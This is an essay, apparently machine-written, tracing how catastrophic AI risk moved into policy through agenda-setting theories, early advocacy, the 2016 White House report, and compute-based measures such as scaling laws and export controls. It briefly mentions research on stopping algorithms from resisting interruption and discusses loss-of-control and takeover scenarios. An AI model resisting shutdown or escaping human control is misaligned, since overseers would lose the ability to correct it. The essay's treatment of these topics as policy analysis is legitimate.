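# How catastrophic AI risk moved from diffuse worry to concrete policy levers

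## How issues reach a government's agenda: the theories this account uses

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction. Researchers have written about it since the 1960s. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. For more than half a century afterwards, governments had no policy lever for the danger, meaning nothing they could set, measure and enforce, such as a licence, a reporting duty or an export ban. They gained several between 2022 and 2024. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, mainly for military reasons, and a year later ordered developers to report any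 model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. The European Union included a similar threshold in its AI Act in 2024.

Advances in AI partly explain why governments acted. Programs that wrote fluent text and working code made the old warnings easier to believe, and nobody could have drafted a sensible rule for systems that did not exist. But these advances do not explain why governments targeted chips and training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) instead of, say, imposing strict liability. Nor do they explain why President Trump revoked the order containing the American reporting duty in January 2025, while models were still improving. Political scientists have studied for fifty years why governments act on some problems and not others, and four of their theories bear on this case: the multiple streams framework, punctuated equilibrium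 theory, the advocacy coalition framework and the issue-attention cycle.

London's congestion charge, a daily fee for driving in the city centre, had a similar history on a smaller scale. In 1964 a panel under the engineer Reuben Smeed told the Ministry of Transport that charging drivers for using busy roads was feasible. No British government took up the idea for London. The charge began 39 years later, in February 2003, under the Mayor of London, an office created in 2000.

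### From the garbage can to three streams

The multiple streams framework grew out of research on universities. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) described "organised anarchies", which are organisations whose members have inconsistent goals, do not understand how the organisation gets its results, and drift in and out of decisions. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice arise separately in such organisations, and decisions depend on which of them happen to meet rather than on a search for the best answer to a given problem. People who have a solution look for places to use it. One of the paper's examples is the computer, which can solve an existing payroll problem, but whose sellers also look for other problems it could solve.

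The paper includes a simulation in which ten decision makers face ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. To settle a choice, the group must spend as much energy on it as its attached problems require in total, and only 60 per cent of the energy spent counts. With 5.5 units available per period, the group has 110 units in all, of which 66 count. Under the heaviest load each problem needs 3.3 units, so the twenty problems need exactly the 66 that count. But in each period both the people and the problems move to whichever open choice looks closest to a decision, so they crowd together and then scatter. Cohen and colleagues found that the group did not usually settle choices by solving the attached problems. Often it decided before any problem had arrived, or after the problems had left for another choice.

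John Kingdon, an American political scientist, applied this picture to the federal government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He kept the separate streams but reduced them to three: problems, policies (his word for worked-out solutions) and politics. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis present the framework in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, where people can see the same problem in more than one way.

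#### Problems

Kingdon distinguished conditions, which people put up with, from problems, which they think government should act on. Slow traffic in central London was a condition for decades. Three things can turn a condition into a problem: an indicator, such as average traffic speed, which had fallen to about ten miles an hour there by the late 1990s; feedback from existing programmes; or a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to the problem.

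Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) gives the standard definition of a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects one place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *From policy theory to application*, are among the scholars who use the term more loosely. They include crises, politicians' personal experiences and even symbols, such as Knut, a polar bear born in Berlin Zoo who came to stand for global warming. The difference matters for AI because a warning from scientists or the launch of an impressive product may alarm people, but it does not meet Birkland's definition unless it reveals a harm. A separate literature on anticipatory policymaking deals with dangers that have produced no such event.

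Numbers and disasters have to be interpreted. Somebody has to persuade officials that slow traffic or an accident calls for public action, and Herweg and colleagues call that person a "problem broker." Brokers are rarely neutral. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Birkland's observation that interest groups, agencies and entrepreneurs use indicators to advance ideas they already prefer.

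#### Solutions and Kingdon's five tests

Meanwhile civil servants, academics, consultants and lobbyists work on proposals, often with no particular crisis in view. Kingdon compared their ideas to molecules in a primeval soup: they collide and combine, and most disappear. Specialists spend years "softening up" colleagues and officials until a new idea sounds familiar. An idea survives, on his account, if it passes five tests:

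- **Technical feasibility.** Officials could actually carry it out. By 2000 London could enforce a charge with cameras that read number plates.
- **Fit with values.** The specialists in the field find it acceptable in principle.
- **Tolerable cost.** The budget can bear it. A road charge brings in money.
- **Public acquiescence.** Voters will at least put up with it. The law reserved the net revenue of London's charge for transport, which made it easier to defend.
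- **Receptive politicians.** Some elected decision maker is willing to take it up.

Herweg and colleagues use four tests, without a separate one for the public. The separate test is worth keeping for AI, because specialists and politicians could agree on a rule long before most voters had heard of the danger.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain why a solution usually has to exist before its problem gets attention. Attention can shift to a new problem in days, but a workable proposal takes years to develop. If specialists started only once politicians were interested, the politicians would be busy with something else by the time the proposal was ready.

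These tests have already proved useful for studying AI policy. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. The documents often discussed ethics, but the events and indicators they cited were overwhelmingly economic and geopolitical, and their broad ethical statements often led to no specific proposal. Schiff tentatively suggests that many ethical aims failed because they were not feasible or did not fit prevailing values. Officials could imagine a technical fix for privacy but had much less idea what to do about inequality. The study covers social and ethical harms in general, so it applies to catastrophic risk only by analogy. The analogy is close, because a fear without a feasible remedy tends to appear in strategy documents without leading to legislation.

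#### Politics, windows and coupling

The politics stream consists of the government and legislature of the day, the interest groups, and what Kingdon called the national mood. Politicians respond to the mood as they perceive it, and they can be wrong. Herweg and colleagues cite research on German labour market reform, where key figures misjudged the mood.

A policy window is a short period in which a problem or a political change makes new policy possible. It can open in the problem stream, through an accident or a worsening indicator, or in the politics stream, through an election, a new minister or a shift in mood. Quite small changes may be enough. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) mentions a newly appointed judge and an argument between parties. In Kingdon's account, interest groups mostly block or amend what is already under discussion and do not open windows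 themselves.

While the window is open, a policy entrepreneur can join the streams, which Kingdon called coupling. A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that spends time, money or reputation to attach a solution to a problem. Parliament created the office of Mayor of London in 1999 and gave it the power to charge drivers. Ken Livingstone won the first election in 2000 and staked his re-election on making the charge work, which is why Herweg and colleagues accept him as an entrepreneur. They also separate two jobs that he combined. The policy entrepreneur develops and promotes the proposal, while the "political entrepreneur" holds elected office and assembles the majority for it. In the AI case, different people have often done these two jobs, with a researcher or think tank promoting the proposal and a senator or minister assembling the majority.

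Some advocates of AI regulation have turned the framework into advice. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a 2026 post for people worried about AI risk, gabsherm argues that laws passed in a crisis consist largely of proposals written before it. The American bank rescue of 2008 grew from a three-page Treasury draft that was months old. The cyber incident reporting law of 2022 drew on more than 80 recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. The cases illustrate the argument well but are weak evidence for it. They all ended in legislation, so they cannot show how often well-prepared proposals fail, and gabsherm concedes that in each case the decisive relationships were inside government.

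### Punctuated equilibrium: long quiet, sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied decades of policy in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) to explain why policy on most subjects barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once.

Their answer begins with limited attention. A cabinet or a congress can deal seriously with only a few matters at a time and leaves the rest to small communities of specialists. Such a community keeps control of its subject as long as it has a favourable policy image and a friendly policy venue. A policy image is the common understanding of an issue, both factual and emotional. A policy venue is an institution with authority to decide the issue, such as a committee, an agency or a state legislature. Opponents who are losing in one venue try to change the image or take the issue to another venue. If they succeed, the change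 can reinforce itself, because a new image attracts new institutions, which spread that image further.

To London drivers, road pricing had the image of one more tax, but its supporters presented it as a way to keep buses moving and pay for more of them. The venue changed too, from ministers who answered to motorists all over the country to a mayor who answered only to Londoners, most of whom did not drive into the centre to work.

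Institutional friction explains why the jumps are so large. Committee stages, vetoes, court challenges and supermajority rules all make it hard for governments to act. Pressure can therefore build for years with little response, and when it overcomes the resistance the change is large. Baumgartner and Jones later looked for this pattern in government budgets. If governments adjusted smoothly to a stream of independent events, yearly changes in spending would roughly follow a normal distribution. The actual distribution has a tall, narrow peak and fat tails, which means it has very many tiny changes, a few enormous ones, and fewer medium-sized ones than a normal distribution would. The usual measure of this shape is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and budget data have a much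 higher one.

This theory shares much with Kingdon's, but while Kingdon focuses on the proposal and the person promoting it, Baumgartner and Jones focus on how people understand the subject and which institution is responsible for it. Moving AI from a science committee to a national security agency, for example, could change policy even if nobody had a new idea.

### Advocacy coalitions and what they refuse to trade

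Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework from the late 1980s. An advocacy coalition is a set of people from different organisations (officials, firms, researchers, campaigners, journalists) who share core beliefs about an issue and coordinate over years. According to Cairney, these shared beliefs hold a coalition together. Coalitions compete within a subsystem devoted to the issue. The effects of a policy may take more than a decade to become clear, so researchers using the framework are meant to observe the subsystem over a similar span.

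Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith sorted beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are general convictions about human nature, freedom and the role of the state, and they hardly ever change. Policy core beliefs apply these convictions to a whole subject, such as whether government should ration road space by price at all. People revise them rarely and usually under pressure. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as a £5 fee, the hours of operation and who is exempt, and coalitions bargain over these. Westminster City Council's objection to the scheme went beyond such details, and it took the mayor to the High Court in 2002 and lost.

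Major change can happen in four ways. A shock from outside the subsystem, such as a recession or a change of government, may redistribute power between coalitions. A failure inside the subsystem may discredit the dominant coalition. Coalitions may learn from evidence over many years, though this tends to alter secondary beliefs more than core ones. Or they may negotiate, typically when both sides find the stalemate intolerable and have no better venue. Cairney adds that technical and mundane issues leave room for routine cooperation. A compute threshold may allow such cooperation as long as it looks like an engineering detail, but this may change once people notice which developers exceed it.

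### Downs and the fading of attention

In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs proposed that public interest in a problem passes through five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, the condition exists and may be at its worst, but only experts and a few interest groups care. The second is alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, when the public notices the problem and expects a quick solution. In the third, people realise how much a solution would cost and what benefits would be lost. In the fourth, interest gradually declines as some people grow discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored. In the fifth, the post-problem stage, the issue receives only occasional attention, although the agencies and programmes created earlier may keep working.

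Downs thought only some problems would follow this path, most likely those that hurt a minority, stem from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and do not stay exciting on their own. Catastrophic AI risk has only the second trait. The danger comes from profitable products, but the feared harm would fall on everyone, and the subject has always been exciting.

Downs relied on his impression of one issue, and others supplied the measurements. In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. The 1970s accounted for 67 per cent of all environmental activity, while the busiest decade for natural resources, which had an earlier wave in the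 1930s, accounted for only 29 per cent. In areas that peaked in the 1940s and 1960s, activity declined after the peak decade but was still on average 66 per cent higher than before it.

Peters and Hogwood also found a gap in Downs's account that matters for AI. He left unclear whether people discover the costs before or after government has acted. If they discover them before, enthusiasm may fade and leave nothing lasting. If they discover them afterwards, an agency with staff, a budget and clients already exists and will defend itself. In London, the mayor extended the charging zone westwards in 2007 and his successor removed the extension a few years later, but the original zone remained. Later studies of what makes attention last have more evidence to use than Downs had, though few can count organisations over half a century.

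### Whether the multiple streams framework can be wrong

Critics complain that Kingdon's framework can explain any outcome after the fact. An analyst can credit a law's passage to an open window and a skilled entrepreneur, or attribute its failure to a closed window or an entrepreneur who wasn't skilled enough. Cairney and Zahariadis warned that the framework can become a "deus ex machina in ex-post argumentation". Loose use has made this problem worse. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the main works, but only 334 explicitly applied the framework. An earlier literature review had found that researchers used Kingdon's terms but defined them differently.

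Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer (2015), in *Straightening the three streams*, replied by restating the framework as hypotheses that evidence could contradict. They also split coupling into two steps, getting a proposal onto the agenda and getting it adopted, so an idea can succeed at the first and fail at the second. In its later wording, the core hypothesis is that agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready, and an entrepreneur promotes the change.

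Herweg and colleagues define what makes each stream "ready". The problem stream is ready when an indicator, an event or feedback has drawn attention to a condition and at least one broker has managed to frame it as a problem. The policy stream is ready when at least one available proposal meets the criteria of survival. The politics stream needs only a key policymaker, such as the responsible minister or an influential legislator, who is actively trying to build a majority. A window in the problem stream opens only if policymakers also think the issue is relevant. The 2015 article ties relevance to re-election, because politicians are far more likely to attend to a condition that could lose them their seats. Researchers should also look for windows that opened and led to nothing.

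This improvement makes some explanations of AI policy harder to defend. No national election before 2023 was decided by the danger of AI, so anyone who says that expert warnings opened a problem window in those years must either show that politicians feared for their seats or give up the electoral condition. Two weaknesses remain. A single case cannot refute a hypothesis that something becomes "more likely", and the history of AI policy is nearly a single case. The criteria of survival can also become circular if the only evidence that politicians found a proposal acceptable is that they adopted it, so evidence of acceptability has to come from before the vote.

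### Four predictions about AI

Each theory yields a prediction about AI policy that the record could contradict.

| Theory | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams framework | Every lever that governments adopted already existed as a worked-out proposal before the window opened | A government adopts a lever that specialists devised only after attention arrived |
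| Punctuated equilibrium theory | Legal change comes in bursts, each following a new image of AI or a move to a new venue | Rules accumulate in small, regular steps within the institutions that already handled technology policy |
| Advocacy coalition framework | The main organisations stay on the same side for years and give way on details before they give way on whether government should restrict AI development | Leading companies or campaign groups change sides on that central question without a major shock or long learning |
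| Issue-attention cycle | Once the costs of restricting AI become plain, attention declines and does not regain its earlier peak | Attention climbs to a new peak after the costs are well known |

Hindsight is a danger here too, because most of the events have already happened, and some of these tests are stricter than others. Specialists produce so many ideas that a determined searcher can find a precursor to almost any law. A fair test of the first prediction therefore requires a document, dated before the window, that names what government would measure and who would have to comply, such as a proposal to require a licence above a specific number of operations. A general call to "regulate advanced AI" is not enough. Bursts are hard to identify in a field with few laws, since two statutes in one year can look like a burst by chance, so the accompanying change of image or venue is the more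 telling part of the second prediction. The years from 2018 to 2026 are also slightly short of the decade that the advocacy coalition framework requires, and a coalition that has held together so far may still split.

The fourth prediction is the easiest to refute and conflicts most with the others. Downs's cycle implies that the 2025 retreat from AI safety policy should have begun a long decline. Under punctuated equilibrium theory, however, a quiet period can end abruptly whenever the issue's image or venue changes again, and a coalition like those Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith described would spend that period drafting its next bill.

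## Concern about AI catastrophe before there was anything to legislate, to 2017

Until about 2017, people who warned that AI could cause a catastrophe seldom asked governments for anything except research money. Some wanted advanced AI sooner. Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He raised the danger as a condition, writing that people would never need to invent anything else, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. In 1970 he hoped that researchers would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and he proposed an association for this, but nobody founded one for at least two decades.

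Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. He soon concluded that such AI would probably be dangerous unless its designers worked out how to give it the right goals. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began working on that technical problem and relied on private donations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. *Timeline of AI safety* dates the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge to 2013 and the Future of Life Institute in the United States to 2014.

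Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership. According to a review by Brundage (2015), the book covers how a system far beyond human ability might arise, the dangers, and strategies for avoiding them. Bostrom favoured international collaboration, but his immediate priorities were more analysis and more people able to do it. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) addresses government policy more directly, listing considerations that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy. These were criteria for evaluating policies, but officials did not yet have any to evaluate.

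Public statements in these years also rarely proposed legal measures against catastrophic AI risk. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by thousands of people, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial." A second letter that July called for a ban on certain autonomous weapons, but it concerned their use in war, not loss of control over AI in general. The institute's Asilomar principles of 2017 included strict safety measures for systems that improve themselves, but named no one to set or check them. Global Neighbours' *Why, When, and How to Regulate AI* groups the principles with the voluntary codes that companies and associations produced at the time. The main exception was the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who told American state governors in July 2017 that they should regulate AI before a disaster happened, though he wanted the new regulator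 to begin by learning about the subject.

### Proposals that nobody took up

A few writers had asked governments for much more. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) collects their ideas. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy called for a complete halt to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. Others proposed regulators, a treaty or worldwide surveillance to find rogue projects. Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer, suggested in 2012 that a limited AGI could carry out the surveillance. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox preferred review boards like those that vet experiments on human subjects. By 2014 there were enough such proposals for a physics journal to publish a survey of them, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014).

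Almost every proposal in Kingdon's "primeval soup" failed at least one of his five tests. Joy's moratorium would have cost a great deal and offended most people in the field. The review boards would have covered universities just as the leading research was moving to companies. The problem with treaties and surveillance was technical feasibility. John McGinnis, a law professor, argued in 2010 that a researcher could work on AGI in a garage, while nuclear weapons need large and visible facilities. *Regulation and AI risk*, a wiki article on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with the view of Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, that regulation might work because governments and large corporations were becoming more prominent in AI. Scherer was right about where the research would happen, but this was far from obvious in 2015. The Alignment Forum version of the article concedes that several advocates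 of regulation had been "vague on the details."

Research funding, which McGinnis preferred to regulation, passed all five tests. It was cheap and familiar, and few people opposed it, but it gave governments no power over a developer who ignored the results.

### The White House report of October 2016

The Obama administration began a series of public workshops on AI in May 2016, including one on safety and control. In June it invited written comments and received 161. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces the comments about long-term risk. Because it is a selection, it shows the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

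People who feared advanced AI and people who ridiculed the fear asked for much the same policy. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction novels and "high-school debate clubs." Nate Soares of MIRI explained that the worry was about machines that pursue their programmed goals too well, not machines that rebel, and advised "against broad regulatory interventions." Bostrom's institute offered four "shovel ready" research topics, including how to stop an algorithm from resisting interruption when interruption would reduce its reward. The comment that came closest to proposing a restriction was from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which reported that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence. It suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated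 decisions in some settings, and gave high-speed financial trading as its example of the danger.

The administration responded with *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy." It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. But its main argument, which did not depend on that timeline, was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended addressing present problems of security, privacy and safety while funding research on the longer term.

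This argument was sound for the options in front of the council, because research and monitoring are worth their modest cost even if the danger never arrives. It does not work for a measure justified only if the danger is real, such as a licence to train the most powerful models, since officials then have to judge how likely the danger is. Nobody had proposed a workable measure of that kind to the council, and most of the commenters who took the danger seriously had asked for research.

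The evidence on dates was weaker, as the council's own footnotes showed. Expert estimates for general AI ranged from 2030 to centuries away. One large review had found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. In a survey of AI researchers, half had put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 per cent or more. This uncertainty could have justified taking precautions as easily as waiting.

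The council recommended that a subcommittee track milestones and report to senior officials, that the government monitor progress abroad, and that industry keep the government informed about its own progress, including whether any milestone was near. This last recommendation resembles the reporting duties of later years, but it was voluntary and didn't specify how to measure progress. The milestones that researchers suggested, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housework and a single method that could replace several existing ones, were too imprecise to form the basis of a legal duty to report. The council also foresaw that competition might make laboratories more secretive and monitoring harder. President Obama was more relaxed. In an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quotes, he thought benchmarks might show general AI coming over three or five decades, in time for "our grandkids"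 to deal with it.

Officials treated other AI risks differently that year. American roads had about one death for every 100 million miles driven, so regulators knew what safety record an automated car had to match, and the road safety agency could already recall unsafe vehicles. In September 2016 the Department of Transportation issued a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers of automated cars. In a follow-on report, the White House called for "aggressive policy action" to help workers whom automation would displace. Mass displacement, like AI catastrophe, was a forecast, but economists had figures on wages and employment, and the government already ran retraining programmes. Displacement was also a nearer prospect, so it is unclear how much of the difference in treatment was due to the figures and programmes alone.

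MIRI called the report "very promising." It had asked for research and no broad regulation, and the council had endorsed both.

### What counted as a problem in federal documents

The subject gained little attention over the next four years, judging by the 63 federal documents that Schiff analysed. He started with the 66 listed on AI.gov, a government website, and dropped one duplicate and two that barely discussed AI. He coded more than 4,100 paragraphs across about 2,300 pages for events, indicators, problems, solutions and general frames, with no second coder to check his judgements. He gave every document equal weight so that a long report on one subject would not dominate the results. The sample leaves out congressional hearings, speeches and lobbying.

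Schiff kept a problem in the analysis only if it came up more than once per document on average. Sixteen problems qualified, with 4,689 mentions between them. AGI had fewer than 63 mentions and dropped out, as did monopoly and misinformation. The most common problem was the risk of failing to realise AI's benefits. Together with workforce skills, security and the performance of AI systems, it made up 44 per cent of the total. Fairness, inequality, civil rights, vulnerable groups and value alignment (whether a system's goals match human values) made up about 16 per cent.

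Ethics was more prominent in the general framing. Officials raised it in 57 of the 63 documents and discussed innovation in 59. But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. Officials often valued ethics for economic reasons, since they thought people who trust AI would adopt it faster.

Schiff classed nearly 96 per cent of the events in the documents as traditional types, such as technical advances and foreign competition, as opposed to scandals, disasters and protests. He also classed warnings from experts as traditional, so the figure cannot show that officials ignored people such as Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. His separate observation that their concerns are "hardly present" is better evidence that they did.

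Schiff adds that agencies took up ethical questions within their existing remit, an explanation that fits Baumgartner and Jones's theory as well as Kingdon's. The road safety agency could deal with crashes of automated cars but not with inequality. No agency was responsible for the risk of losing control of an AI system, so the issue had no policy venue.

### Why the danger remained a condition

In Kingdon's terms, catastrophic AI risk in 2017 was still a condition rather than a problem. Nobody had an indicator that rose as the danger grew. Surveys recorded researchers' guesses about dates, and the most memorable figure for the stakes was half a joke. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, recalled in his comment to the White House that Good had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth at 100 thousand million pounds and his own machine's at a million times that. Good added that "the sign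 is uncertain," meaning that the value could be negative.

There was no focusing event either, at least by Birkland's definition. Goertzel and Joel Pitt suggested in 2012 that regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik moment," an achievement that would make it evident to everyone that AGI was possible. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and Perry and Uuk count the match as such a moment. It drew attention in China to the future of AI, much as Sputnik had made Americans want better rockets, but it hurt nobody and revealed no harm.

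The policy image came from science fiction. The council described the loss of human control as a long-standing science fiction subject that recent remarks by industry leaders had brought back to notice. Reporters also drew on science fiction. Mlot (2016), in *White House*, covered the report under a headline telling readers not to worry about killer robots, and began with what films teach about AI that governments create. A group within the Association for Computing Machinery, another professional body, blamed public fear partly on "celebrity non-experts." An official who took up the issue would have had to defend it against both jokes and objections from the computing profession.

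A simpler explanation is that officials believed the experts who told them general AI was decades away. That accounts for their lack of urgency, but not for why they took no easy precaution, such as requiring companies to report on their most advanced systems. Kingdon's framework helps explain this. The recommendation that industry should keep the government informed shows that officials wanted the information, but they had no precise account of what to ask for.

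### An early complaint about the proposals

Perry and Uuk, one an independent researcher and the other at an effective altruism group in Estonia, were among the first to argue that researchers had studied at length what governments should do about AI risk but had largely neglected how governments make policy. Dafoe, a political scientist, had called in 2017 for urgent research on AI "grand strategy" and acknowledged that designing and enacting policy would take much more work. Perry and Uuk wanted that work to become its own subfield.

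They used Goertzel's surveillance AI to show what it would involve. They asked whether a law creating the system could pass, whether it would still do what its drafters intended after a legislature had amended it and an agency had carried it out, and whether the agency would later turn the system to other uses. A proposal that fails on any of these points may not reduce risk at all, however good the reasoning behind it.

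Perry and Uuk also argued that the type of policy determines the politics around it. A basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI would move money between classes and divide the country, while safety standards would mostly concern regulators, experts and companies. Advocates of either would struggle to find supporters, because people rarely organise around a danger that seems remote, abstract and uncertain. Policy windows are also rare, so they suggested that advocates might first work on present-day AI problems and get to know the officials they would later need.

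Their paper is mostly a long list of questions, and they proposed no policy lever of their own. They did identify the difficulty that had defeated earlier proposals, which was that AI risk is hard to measure. They compared it with noise pollution, which is easy to identify and manage because officials can measure it in decibels. Researchers later proposed computing power as the quantity to measure for AI.

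## How computing power came to be seen as something governments could regulate, 2018–2022

Between 2018 and 2022, training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, became the closest thing AI policy had to a standard measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts from the size of the model and the amount of data. Researchers first used it to forecast AI progress. Analysts in Washington then took an interest in the chips that perform these operations, though they wrote far more about trade and national security than about loss of control over AI.

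### Counting the arithmetic

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. During training, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction.

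Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out what this costs. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so the cost is 2 operations per parameter per token. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4 more. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, total training compute C is therefore:

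C ≈ 6 × N × D

Applied to three well-known models, GPT-3 from OpenAI and Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind, the rule gives these totals:

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | 6 × N × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.04 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.88 × 10²³ |

The parameter and token counts come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which puts Gopher's actual total at 5.76 × 10²³. The rule's estimate for Gopher is about an eighth too low because it leaves out some of the computation. That error hardly matters when models differ by factors of thousands, but it would matter to a company just under a legal limit.

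An inspector who knew how many chips a company had, how fast they were and how long they ran could also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, and check the company's own figure against it. For example, a thousand chips that each perform 100 trillion useful operations a second would need about five weeks to train GPT-3. The inspector and the company would need to count operations in the same way. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the conventions OpenAI adopted in 2018, which were to count additions and multiplications separately, ignore the precision of the numbers, and estimate the operations chips actually performed instead of their theoretical maximum.

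### What scaling laws added

A count of operations is of little use to a regulator unless it indicates something about the resulting model. Kaplan and colleagues found such a link for language models. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. When developers divided their compute well between model size and data, loss fell as a power law, in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Ten times as much compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times as much. The pattern held across eight orders of magnitude, and details such as the number of layers made little difference.

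These improvements were small for the large sums spent, but they were predictable. A company could estimate what a bigger model would achieve before paying for it, and an outsider who knew the company's compute could make a similar estimate.

For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found instead that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The earlier experiments had used the same training schedule regardless of the amount of data, which made short training runs look less effective than they could be. To test this finding, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks and beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU,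 a broad multiple-choice exam.

This result ruled out parameter count as a measure for regulators, since a limit on size would have caught Gopher and missed a better model. But it also showed that training compute was an imperfect measure, because two models trained with the same amount can differ a good deal in ability, depending on how well their developers used it. Hoffmann's rule of thumb was about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately train small models on far more data than this because small models are cheaper to run.

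Loss is also an imperfect guide to capability. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model's loss can fall steadily while its performance on particular tasks jumps suddenly. Some researchers attribute part of the suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an almost correct answer to a maths problem. This is limited reassurance to a regulator worried that a model could help design a pathogen, because only a working answer matters in that case. Officials could use compute to decide which models to examine, but not to predict what they would find.

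### From forecasting to export policy

The idea of controlling AI through hardware is older than the scaling laws. One early advocate, Anthony Berglas, had already abandoned it as unworkable when Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at MIT, revived it in a more practical form in March 2018. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) complained that policy reports, including the White House report of 2016, mentioned computing power only in passing, as something that had enabled recent advances. He argued that hardware is more centralised than software and data and easier to monitor and control, and he named export controls and trade policy as existing tools. His concerns were surveillance, unemployment and conflict between states. He also warned that the opportunity "may not be permanent", since researchers might learn to train good models with less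 computation, and fear of losing access to chips would give them a reason to try.

Two months later, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, the rate associated with Moore's law, would have produced sevenfold growth. OpenAI concluded that people should prepare for systems far more capable than those of the day.

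Others doubted this reading almost at once. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long experiments could keep growing so fast. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that the data could support the opposite conclusion, because if six years of progress had needed 300,000 times as much computation, progress might slow sharply once budgets stopped growing. The objection was reasonable, and computation did grow more slowly than OpenAI's figure, with Sastry and colleagues citing a doubling time of about six months for 2010 to 2023. But the sceptics and OpenAI agreed that progress depended on very large amounts of computation, which was the main point for policy.

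The next steps came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre that opened at Georgetown University in January 2019. Congress had told the Department of Commerce to consider export controls on emerging technologies, and the department had asked for comments. CSET's director, Jason Matheny, replied on 10 January with *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (Matheny 2019). He advised against controls on general AI software and called AI chips "not currently desirable" as a target. The United States had once blocked the sale of Intel processors for a Chinese supercomputer, but China designed its own, and the machine was the fastest in the world for two years.

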